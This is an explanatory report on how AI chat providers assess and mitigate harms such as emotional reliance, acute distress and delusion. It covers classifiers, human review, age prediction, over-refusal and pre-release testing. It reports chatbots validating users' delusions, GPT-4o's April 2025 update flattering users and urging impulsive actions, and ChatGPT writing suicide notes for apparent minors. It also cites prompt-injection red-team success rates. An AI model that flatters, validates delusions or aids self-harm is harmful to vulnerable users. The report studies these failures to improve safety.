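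OpenAI has gone further than Appendix 1.4 requires. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that the company added emotional reliance as a safety risk and that clinicians helped it define unhealthy attachment. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a paper from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, recommends that the AI Act recognise psychological damage from dependency, even without physical harm. Until the Act does so, providers largely decide for themselves whether to assess emotional reliance under the Code.

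### The American profiles and a catalogue of causes

NIST's profile for generative AI, published in July 2024, a year before the EU's Code, is also voluntary. It contains 12 categories of risk and more than 200 suggested actions. One category, "human-AI configuration", covers what can go wrong between a person and a system, including overreliance and "emotional entanglement". Stanford Law School's *Emotional Entanglement in Generative AI* (2024) singled out this category when the profile was still a draft. One of NIST's suggested actions also lists emotional entanglement among the psychological impacts for organisations to consider. The Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of security and privacy controls, reproduces this action.

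NIST named the hazard more than a year before OpenAI changed GPT-5 to discourage exclusive attachment. Someone still had to decide that it was important enough to test for, so identifying the hazard was not what held providers back, at least in this case.

The Berkeley profile gives more help with that decision. Barrett and colleagues wrote it so that developers could use it without "great certainty" about each end use, and they incorporate many of NIST's actions. They want developers to consider how bad an impact could be as well as how likely it is, especially if it is irreversible, and to keep track of important risks that nobody can measure yet. That would have been the right way to treat emotional reliance in 2024. They also point out that a model can manipulate people by accident when it interacts with users who are vulnerable or inclined to treat it as human, and they mention a suicide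 that reportedly resulted in part from conversations with a chatbot.

In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), Gipiškis and colleagues start from causes, cataloguing sources of risk in general-purpose AI and measures for managing them. The catalogue is meant for people who write safety standards. They compare it with MITRE ATLAS, which also pairs threats with countermeasures but covers only security. Such a catalogue is most useful to an engineer who already suspects a problem and wants to know what might be causing it. It does not replace a procedure like the EU's, in which someone has to decide which risks apply to a particular model and estimate them.

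### What a longer list cannot do

One way to cover missing risks is to write a longer list. In 2024 Yi Zeng and colleagues compiled a taxonomy of 314 risk categories from eight government and 16 company policies. It let researchers compare what companies prohibited and gave testers a large set of topics to write questions about. But a taxonomy built from existing policies can contain only hazards that somebody had already written a rule about.

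A longer list does not help an assessor set priorities either, because it doesn't show how often each hazard occurs in a particular assistant or how much damage it does there. An assessor who gives equal time to 314 categories will spend too little on the worst ones. Hazards can also be more dangerous together than separately, as when a user with a developing delusion has a long conversation with a sycophantic assistant. A list of 314 categories has 49,141 possible pairs, and many more groups of three.

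Broad headings can also hide a hazard that is on the list. The online risk database PromptRiskDB lists *Exploiting emotional dependence on AI assistants* under "Overreliance and unsafe use". An accountant's trust in a wrong tax figure would presumably fall under the same heading. An assistant that admits uncertainty would help the accountant, but not someone so attached to the assistant that they have stopped seeing friends. An assessor who tested only for misplaced trust in answers could mark "overreliance" as covered without examining attachment. The entry also shows no linked mitigations, so an assessor who finds it must still work out what to do about the problem.

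### A row for a user in acute distress

A provider can instead base a row in its risk record on the user's condition and the possible harm. The row might describe the hazardous situation as "A user in acute distress receives a reply that worsens the crisis or delays help." The harm is serious injury or death, so the severity is "significant" on the scale the medical practice used. The row does not mention a use, because the situation can arise in almost any conversation.

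| The conversation began as | How distress might appear | Why the assistant might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Homework | A student worried about an essay writes that failing the course would be the end of everything | Students exaggerate before deadlines |
| Coding | At four in the morning, a programmer pastes in the same error for the fifth time and adds that his family would be better off without him | One sentence follows 200 lines of code |
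| Role-play | A character says goodbye to his children, and the details begin to match the user's own life | Despair is normal in fiction |

In all three cases the assistant should recognise that the user may be in danger, put the person's safety ahead of the original task, and help them reach someone who can keep them safe. It should not give information that makes self-harm easier, whether the request comes as a chemistry question or as dialogue for a character. The provider can write these requirements once, and they will apply even to uses nobody has thought of.

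A single row also shows the size of the risk. Suppose an assistant handles a billion conversations a week, one in 2,000 involves acute distress, and the assistant responds badly in one in 200 of those. These invented figures give 500,000 conversations with people in distress and 2,500 bad replies a week. If the provider divided the same conversations evenly among 100 uses, each use would have 25 bad replies in 10 million conversations, and an assessor could reasonably rate the risk as "unlikely" for every use.

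The opening of the conversation still matters when the provider tests the assistant. If role-play accounted for 5% of the conversations with people in distress, and the assistant failed in one in 20 of those role-play conversations, they would produce 1,250 of the 2,500 bad replies. A provider that tested only plain statements of distress would miss that half. The row therefore needs tests with many different openings, including some where a sad character doesn't reflect the user's own distress, because novelists will switch the feature off, if they can, when the assistant interrupts every sad story with a helpline number.

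The 2,500 figure is also a count of bad replies, not injuries. Some people would ignore the reply or get help elsewhere, and no test of the model can show how many.

### Whether lists of harms are any more complete

This approach can replace one incomplete list with another. The severity scale for the booking chatbot had no level for a breach of privacy, and the EU's four specified risks leave out emotional reliance. Broad categories of harm, like broad categories of use, also give testers very little guidance. "Harm to mental health", for example, covers almost everything.

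A list of harms, however, becomes outdated more slowly than a list of uses. New uses appear whenever a provider adds a feature, but most of them lead to harms that doctors, courts and insurers have long known. Using an AI as a confidant was new to most people in 2022, but loneliness, neglected work and suicide were already familiar. A provider that had never thought of the confidant role could still have listed the case of a user in acute distress, which would have covered the worst outcome but not a slow withdrawal from friends.

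Using several starting points also helps, because a hazard is overlooked only if all of them miss it. If three methods each missed 30% of hazards independently, all three would miss only 2.7%. In practice, the methods tend to miss the same hazards, partly because the same employees apply all three and partly because the published lists draw on each other. If they missed exactly the same hazards, the figure would stay at 30%.

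A provider can get an idea of what is missing by having two teams search for hazards separately. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. If team A finds 40 hazards, team B finds 50, and 25 are on both lists, then:

**estimated total ≈ (40 × 50) / 25 = 80**

Team B found 25 of team A's 40 hazards, or 62.5%. If team B found the same share of all hazards, then the total is 80, because it found 50 and 50 is 62.5% of 80. The two teams together found 65 different hazards, so about 15 have not been found.

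The estimate is reliable only if the teams work independently and all hazards are about equally easy to find. Two teams of engineers from the same office might find 35 of the same hazards. The formula would then give a total of 57, and the teams, having found 55, would conclude that they had missed only two. The more alike the teams are, the more complete their list appears, so the second team should include people such as psychiatric nurses, teachers and parents, who have seen different things go wrong.

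## Safeguards that do not depend on knowing the use

Generic safeguards work without anyone knowing in advance what people will use the assistant for. A provider needs them for identified hazards such as a user in acute distress, which can arise whether the conversation began with homework, code or role-play. Large providers use several at once because each acts on different information and fails in different circumstances. In Guide 51's order of preference, training the model comes closest to safe design, classifiers and account bans are guards, and usage policies belong with warnings and instructions.

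### Usage policies

A usage policy lists what users agree not to do with the assistant. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company may prohibit threats, harassment, weapons development and attempts to get around its safeguards, among other things. The policy gives the company grounds to close an account when it finds a breach and gives its engineers a list of things to detect, but it does not prevent misuse by itself.

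Users may not follow instructions, and someone in a crisis is especially unlikely to. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), which reprints an investigation by the Observer, reports that OpenAI has argued in court that users who came to harm had broken its terms of service. One was Adam Raine, who died at 16. Whatever the argument's legal merit, an assessor can't count those terms as protection for a suicidal teenager. Many harmful conversations also don't break any rules.

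### Training the model to follow written principles

Providers write down how the model should behave and then train it accordingly. OpenAI's document is the Model Spec, and *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company applied it to mental health. Staff wrote detailed guides to what good and bad replies look like in sensitive conversations. Clinicians checked the definitions, wrote ideal answers and rated the model's replies. OpenAI then trained the model further and measured the result.

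Training is the most general of these safeguards because it affects every reply and doesn't require anything to be detected first. But its failures are hard to see. A filter leaves a record when it blocks something, whereas nothing marks a flattering reply as a failure. OpenAI uses AI judges to look for such failures across millions of conversations, and some of the problems found this way appeared imperceptible to users.

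Safeguards are particularly weak in long conversations. One reason, according to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people”*, is that a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the system drops the oldest messages when a chat exceeds the limit. By the fourth hour, the model may no longer have access to something the user disclosed in the first.

Some models avoid this weakness. Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at City University of New York, tested five models with a simulated vulnerable user whose beliefs grew steadily more delusional. Grok 4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro validated the delusions and sometimes advised the user on how to act on them. The Pulitzer Center reports that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed safe and became safer as the conversation went on. The test shows that a provider can build a model that uses a long conversation to recognise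 a crisis, but it can't show what caused the gap, because the models differ in more than their safety training. Google has since updated Gemini, and Nicholls says the newer version appears safer.

### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A classifier is a program that scores a message, an image or a draft reply for some category, such as self-harm or malware. When the score passes a threshold set by the provider, the system may block the content, show a helpline number, change the model's instructions or alert a reviewer. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time.

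Detection works best when the content itself is the problem. A known child abuse image is illegal whoever uploads it, whereas someone who writes "I can't do this any more" may be suicidal or just frustrated with a spreadsheet. To find child sexual abuse material, OpenAI uses a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such material, between January and June 2026, or about 700 a day. This figure does not show how much the system missed.

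A classifier that scores one message at a time will also miss danger that builds up slowly. In May 2026, OpenAI announced "safety summaries", short notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT can use them in later conversations, and OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time. In difficult test cases spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

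OpenAI did not publish the starting rates for these percentages. A 39% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 56% or from 70% to 97%, which would leave very different numbers of bad replies. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors. A mistaken note about a user could make the assistant more cautious with that person in unrelated conversations.

A detector also achieves nothing if no action follows. According to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people"*, the Raine family alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm and no one intervened. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) also found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Allan Brooks, a user whom the chatbot drew into a month of delusions.

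### Routing to another model

A router also begins with detection, but it lets the conversation continue. When a conversation looks sensitive, the router assigns the next reply to a model that handles such conversations better. OpenAI had added a router of this kind to ChatGPT by October 2025.

A wrong decision by the router usually does little harm, because the user still gets an answer and no employee has to read the chat. Moving a deluded user from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 could make a large difference, because in Nicholls's test GPT-4o was consistently dangerous and GPT-5.2 was consistently safe.

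The router still has to detect the problem, and the switch may be unwelcome. Some users had become so attached to GPT-4o that OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers after trying to retire it. Someone that attached may leave if the familiar voice changes in the middle of a crisis.

### Why most flags are wrong

Several of these safeguards depend on finding a few people among a very large number of users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of users active in a given week (the base rate) have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

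Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of the people who are in danger. Suppose its specificity is 99%, meaning that it leaves alone 99% of the people who are not. Both figures are invented, and for a judgement this difficult they are generous. Among a million users:

1. 1,500 people are in danger (0.15% of 1,000,000).
2. The classifier flags 1,425 of them and misses 75.
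3. The other 998,500 people are not in danger, but the classifier flags 1% of them, or 9,985.
4. Of the 11,410 people flagged, 1,425 are in danger, which is 12.5%, or about one in eight.

With p for the base rate, s for sensitivity and c for specificity, the general formula is:

**share of flags that are right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − c))**

Most flags are wrong because people who are not in danger outnumber those who are by 666 to one. Even a small error rate in the larger group produces more false flags than there are people in danger. OpenAI compares this to medical screening, where a highly accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

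The provider can improve the ratio, but not by making the classifier more sensitive.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Correctly flagged | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 1,425 | 75 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 99% | 99% | 1,485 | 15 | 9,985 | 13% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 1,425 | 75 | 999 | 59% |
| 70% | 99.9% | 1,050 | 450 | 999 | 51% |

Achieving the results in the third row requires a better classifier. If a provider instead raises the threshold on its existing classifier, the results are closer to the last row, where about half the flags are right but the classifier misses 450 people in danger.

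A second check helps more. If another equally accurate classifier examined the 11,410 flagged people and its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would keep 1,354 correct flags and about 100 wrong ones, so 93% of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice the mistakes overlap. For example, a novelist's farewell scene that triggers the first classifier will probably trigger the second.

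Wrong flags also add up over time. If each week's wrong flags fell on users at random, about 41% of users who were never in danger would receive at least one in a year (1 − 0.99⁵²). More likely, the same people, such as crime writers, nurses and people with a dark sense of humour, would be flagged repeatedly.

How far a provider can act on a flag therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Adding a helpline number to 9,985 replies that don't need one is a nuisance, but sending the police to 9,985 homes would be a disaster, because people would be hurt in some of those visits. A first flag can reasonably trigger a gentler answer or a change of model, while a message to a parent or the police should wait for much stronger evidence.

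### Human review and account enforcement

Human reviewers provide some of that evidence. OpenAI says that automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then read the exchange in context and look for any pattern over time. They dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer review or find that the user broke the rules. For serious breaches, the company closes the account, looks for others belonging to the same person and tries to prevent new ones. Users can appeal. OpenAI investigates a small number of cases further, and notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people.

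Having people review the flags is expensive because of the base rate. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each of the 11,410 flags that a million users would produce in a week, the reading would take 951 hours. For ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, it would take more than 32,000 people working 35 hours a week. A provider with fewer reviewers has to either flag fewer people, and so miss more of those in danger, or leave most flags to software.

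OpenAI's actual review team appears to be far smaller. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes "a tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages.

Her comparison also fits the privacy problem. In the example above, seven of every eight people whose conversations a reviewer opened would not have been in danger, and many would have written things they had told nobody else. OpenAI limits reviewers' access and binds them to confidentiality, which makes a leak less likely, but a stranger has still read the chat.

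People read chats to improve models as well as to review safety. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to rate ChatGPT's replies to real users, partly to make it less sycophantic. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. An assessor who adds human reading as a safeguard should therefore record the privacy risk it creates, just as the medical practice had to assess the false alarms from its symptom detector.

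Experts also sometimes disagree with each other. OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time when they rated whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable. They did not rate the danger to the user, which may be easier or harder to judge. Still, a provider shouldn't treat one reviewer's decision as the correct answer when it tests its classifier.

Reviewers can make the mistake of relying on a ban alone, which takes the assistant away from a dangerous person but leaves the people around that person exposed. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of a person who later carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The company did not tell the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for that in 2026, as Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports. The province has sued OpenAI, though no court has yet tested its claims, according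 to Sharma (2026) in *B.C. sues OpenAI*.

In the other case, OpenAI passed information about a Brazilian farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer was accused of using ChatGPT to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the boy if the accusation is true, but the farmer's messages alone are poor evidence of what he meant.

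OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not disclose how many led to arrests, how many flags the referrals were drawn from or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Without those figures, nobody outside OpenAI can estimate how many referrals were mistaken or how many threats the reviewers missed. The company has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to publishing particular figures.

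OpenAI treated danger to the user differently. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the company said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. This was defensible given the number of wrong flags, but it also meant that helping a suicidal user depended almost entirely on the quality of the reply.

Users can report bad answers, which gives reviewers evidence that no classifier has selected. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, says in *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* that it sent OpenAI 20 reports of harmful content and received one response, which did not address the problem. Twenty reports from one organisation are a small test, but users who get no answer have little reason to report the next failure.

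### Age prediction and parental controls

An age prediction system estimates from an account and its activity whether the user is under 18. If it predicts a minor, the assistant applies stricter rules. The system mistakes some adults for minors, who then lose answers they are entitled to, and some minors for adults, who then get the adult version. If an assistant had 100 million teenage users, failing to recognise even 5% of them would leave 5 million without the extra protection.

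This risk grows with the difference between the two versions. OpenAI planned an "adult mode" for ChatGPT that would allow sexual conversations, then delayed it after advisers warned about emotional attachment and the number of minors who might gain access, according to OECD's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026).

Even a correct prediction protects a teenager only if the stricter version works. In 2025, ChatGPT wrote three suicide notes for researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl. It also often gave them useful information, such as a crisis hotline, as PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reports. An assessor who only counted how often the hotline appeared would have judged those conversations safer than they were.

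Common Sense Media, a US child-safety group, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens extensively and rated it an unacceptable risk in October 2026. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that it failed in five key areas. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that some of the promised protections did not work as OpenAI had described. Testers look for failures, so their results do not show how often an ordinary teenager encounters one. They do show that a provider should test a teen version before recording it as an effective safeguard.

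Parental controls involve an adult who knows the teenager. A parent links their account to the teenager's and chooses the settings, but cannot read the conversations. If software and trained reviewers detect signs of acute distress, OpenAI may alert the parent by email, text message or phone notification, with only the information needed to keep the teenager safe. The controls do nothing for a teenager whose parents never link the accounts, and an alert can make matters worse if the parent is the cause of the distress. In April 2026 OpenAI announced a similar feature that lets adults name a trusted contact.

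### Staged and vetted access

A provider can also limit who gets a model. In a staged release, it starts with few users and applications, then adds more as monitoring increases its confidence. With vetted access, it checks customers' identity or credentials before giving them a capability with high potential for misuse. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) includes both in a list of 27 measures.

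Both safeguards work better for dangerous capabilities than for everyday harms. If a harm affects one person in 100,000, there is about a 90% chance that nobody in a first group of 10,000 users would suffer it. Early users may also be unusually confident with technology, or use the assistant mainly for work.

A provider can confirm through vetting that a chemist works at a real laboratory, but not that the chemist has been drinking since a divorce. If the provider required an interview before anyone could discuss loneliness, it would no longer be offering a general assistant.

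### The cost of refusing

Every safeguard that blocks or softens answers will sometimes do so for people with good reasons for asking, a problem known as over-refusal. For example, a nurse may ask about a fatal dose, a historian may ask how a massacre happened, and a parent whose toddler has swallowed tablets may need to know how many are dangerous. Refusing the parent could cause the injury the safeguard was meant to prevent.

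The providers openly accept in their rules that some harmless questions will get less helpful answers. OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that ChatGPT would give less practical information about weapons to users it believes are under 18. *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* (Chen, 2026) reports that the limits apply even if a question "appears harmless". Rijo reports that ChatGPT would also give users of every age less detail about past mass attacks.

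Suppose teenagers ask 100,000 questions about firearms, and ten come from people planning violence. A rule that restricts answers to all of them would give hunters, gamers and students less helpful answers to the other 99,990. That may be worth it, since a school shooting is so much worse than an unhelpful answer. But if the people planning violence could easily find the same information elsewhere, the rule would prevent little harm and everyone else would still get less help. The case for a broad rule is strongest when the information is both very dangerous and hard to get.

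A partial answer can withhold less from legitimate users than a full refusal. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse the unsafe part of a request and respond cautiously to the rest, an approach it calls safe completion. The historian can learn why a massacre happened and who ignored the warnings, without getting a plan that someone could copy.

OpenAI also tested whether its safety summaries made ordinary conversations worse and found no meaningful difference in which replies users preferred. This is encouraging, but an average over everyday chats would barely change if the assistant became much less useful to a few thousand nurses. A provider could also improve its safety results by refusing more, so it needs to test harmless requests that look dangerous and report the share of these the assistant refuses alongside the share of dangerous requests it answers.

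### What experts expected in 2024

Before most of this evidence existed, Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts how effective the 27 measures would be. Depending on the risk, 51% to 84% agreed that filtering inputs and outputs would work, compared with 70% to 91% for reporting incidents and sharing security information, and 70% to 86% for risk assessment before release. At least 91% of the experts considered each measure technically feasible.

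These are opinions about measures under favourable conditions. Uuk and colleagues list as one limitation that the survey assumed the law would require the measures, companies would carry them out well and competent regulators would supervise them. Only six people, or 7.9% of the sample, came from industry, where staff would know most about the practical difficulties.

The survey also covered four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Nobody rated how well a filter would protect a lonely or delusional user. A provider that adopted all the most popular measures in 2024 could still have had no evidence that they would help such a user.

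### Malicious and vulnerable users

Providers designed much of their protection to stop people who intend harm. When some ChatGPT users began to lose touch with reality, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

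A malicious user usually wants something the assistant should not provide, such as working malware, so the request can reveal the danger. A vulnerable user, however, may ask only permitted questions and still be harmed by the assistant's friendly agreement. Tom Pollak, a neuropsychiatrist at King's College London, and colleagues have described how such cases commonly develop. People start with practical questions, come to trust the chatbot, move on to personal or philosophical subjects and end up in a loop of validation. The Pulitzer Center reports that helpline messages can miss this slower process because they respond to acute crises.

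Refusing a malware author's request withholds the malware, and closing the account makes the next attempt harder. The same responses could harm someone who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts. A refusal may confirm to them that nobody wants to listen, and closing the account could remove the only place where they had talked about it. The assistant has to keep talking with them in a way that lowers the danger and helps them reach other people.

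Most vulnerable users are not trying to defeat safeguards, so a simple measure that a determined attacker would ignore may help protect them. According to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's safety researchers suggested reminding people to take a break during very long sessions, which requires only measuring session length. Some colleagues thought the study behind the idea was too small and not rigorously designed, and the company dropped it, returning to it months later after reports of severe effects. The doubts about the study may have been fair, but a reminder imposes little burden and is easy to remove, so it needed less evidence than a ban or a call to the police.

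A user in distress can also be a threat to others. Futurism describes a man who came to believe, in conversations with ChatGPT, that his elderly mother was trying to poison him. He killed her and then himself. A provider with separate teams for threats and distress needs a way for them to share cases that involve both.

The Observer's investigation opens with the case of Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker, which is a useful test of all these safeguards. He began using Grok to find ways of earning money from home, but was soon talking to it for hours at a time about God and quantum mechanics. It agreed with everything he said. He stopped sleeping, and in April 2025 he was in a psychiatric hospital. His doctors believe that extended use of the chatbot led to a psychotic episode, though he also had a history of trauma and drug use.

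No usage policy forbids a question about time and gravity. A classifier for violence would have found little in such messages, Jim was well over 18, and a reviewer would have had no obvious reason to open his account. Training the model to challenge his ideas might have helped, and so might a reminder after several hours.

Jim told Grok from hospital that doctors had detained him, and it gave him a list of advice. He then opened a new chat and asked strange, abstract questions, which Grok answered enthusiastically. A safety summary from the first chat might have prompted a more careful reply in the second.

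## Testing before release when the tests cannot cover every use

Providers test an assistant before release to check whether its safeguards work and whether the model has picked up new faults. They cannot try every use, so they combine several kinds of test. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company did this that spring and still released a model with a serious fault.

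### What each kind of test can show

A fixed question set is a list of prompts that the provider gives every new model. A grader, often another AI model, marks the answers. The sets in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. They include harmless requests on sensitive subjects, so Anthropic can count needless refusals as well as dangerous answers.

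Asking every model the same questions lets the provider compare versions. Without standing instructions, Fable 5.1 handled 94.67% of the harmful requests safely, compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5. Most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, Fable 5.1 refused to name a dose for injection, then gave specific details of how to inject more safely. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly and flags many answers like this, so the score depends on the grading rules as well as the model. The provider also cannot learn from a fixed set of questions how a model would handle questions outside it.

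Expert testers can notice problems that no test question was written to find. They talk to the model freely, or read its conversations, and describe what seems wrong. Anthropic's policy experts found that Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes abandoned a limit it had already set. Engineers could not have learned this from a percentage score. But a few dozen experts can hold only a limited number of conversations, and their impressions are hard to weigh against test scores.

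Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, can prove that a model has a weakness but not that it has none, because another attacker, or the same one with more attempts, might succeed where one failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from Gray Swan, a company that attacked the model with malicious instructions hidden in material the model was working on. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous model. Such tests would not have helped Jim, the sign-maker who ended up in hospital, because he was not trying to get anything forbidden.

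Simulated long conversations come closer to Jim's case. Anthropic's experts describe an imaginary user's personality, aims and tactics, and an older Claude model plays that user in a conversation with the new model. Fable 5.1 answered safely 99.3% of the time on single messages about suicide and self-harm, but it behaved appropriately throughout in only 60% of the simulated conversations, plus or minus 14 percentage points.

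Some of that drop occurs because a longer conversation has more chances to go wrong. But a model that gets 99.3% of its replies right would get ten in a row right about 93% of the time, so length alone probably doesn't explain a fall to 60%. The simulated user also keeps steering the conversation towards harm.

The figure rose to 94% with the standing instructions of Anthropic's own app. The provider therefore has to test both the bare model and the assistant people will use. A deployer that builds on the model without safety instructions may get a figure closer to 60%.

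OpenAI runs similar simulations for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, but it reports the share of messages that were safe, while Anthropic reports the share of whole conversations. If 95% of a model's replies are safe and its mistakes are independent, only about 60% of its ten-reply conversations will be entirely safe. Someone comparing the two companies' figures could therefore conclude that two equally safe models differ greatly.

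A simulated user has only the problems that an expert imagined, and it can't show how a real user might lose sleep and return the next night in a worse state. The provider therefore also needs to test with real people. In a small user trial, or A/B test, some users get the new model while others keep the old one, and the provider compares their ratings, preferences and patterns of use. These users bring their own purposes, including ones nobody listed in advance. However, the provider sees only what it measures, and users may well give a thumbs-up to an assistant that has just flattered them into a bad decision.

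### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was a model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. In one stage of training for such an update, the model answers prompts, several reward signals score the answers, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

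For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tried it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably pushed the model further towards agreement.

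The new model then went through the usual tests. It did well on the fixed question sets, including those for behaviour, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but sycophancy was not on their list of things to look for, and several were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk for some time and the company had written in its Model Spec that the model should avoid it. OpenAI researchers were also studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.

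OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update that had good scores and happy users because a few testers had a bad feeling about it. The company released the update, starting on Thursday 24 April and finishing on Friday. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

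OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call". The software developer Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and the A/B test over the testers. That seems right, but the A/B test had a deeper problem. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used users' approval to check the result. A larger trial would only have made the company more confident in the wrong answer. The trial was also poorly suited to finding harm that takes time to appear. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

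A warning as vague as "slightly off" can be a reason to run another test, even when it is too weak to justify stopping a launch. If OpenAI stopped every update that some tester disliked, it would release very few. But the testers could have written 50 messages in which someone announces a foolish plan, put them to the old and new models, and compared the answers in an afternoon.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as possible reasons to stop a launch, even if nobody could measure them precisely and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations.

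OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-5, that August and listed reduced sycophancy among its advances. In October the company added test sets for emotional reliance and for signs of delusion or mania, as its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes. These tests should help catch another update like the one in April, but they are less likely to catch a kind of fault that nobody has thought to measure.

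### What a clean result proves

Suppose a provider runs 3,000 tests and the assistant passes them all. The true failure rate could still be above zero, and a simple formula known as the rule of three shows how far above. If the assistant fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The provider looks for the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

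**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00, to two decimal places. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

**p ≈ 3 / n**

If a model has no failures in 3,000 tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures this would allow in a billion conversations |
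|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

The true failure rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but the provider cannot know that from the tests alone. A single failure in 3,000 tests would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

The formula also makes assumptions that are easy to break. The tests have to be independent, and 3,000 prompts often aren't. If a team wrote 30 situations and had software reword each one 100 times, the assistant might pass or fail all the versions of a situation together. The provider would then have something closer to 30 tests, with an upper bound of about 10%. The grader also has to recognise every failure. If it misses half, the bound for 3,000 tests doubles to 0.2%.

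Most importantly, the tests have to resemble real use. The bound applies only to conversations drawn from the same mixture as the test prompts. If all 3,000 prompts are plain, single questions in English, a clean result gives no bound for a four-hour conversation in Portuguese. OpenAI could have tested the April version of GPT-4o on a million arithmetic questions without learning whether it flattered users.

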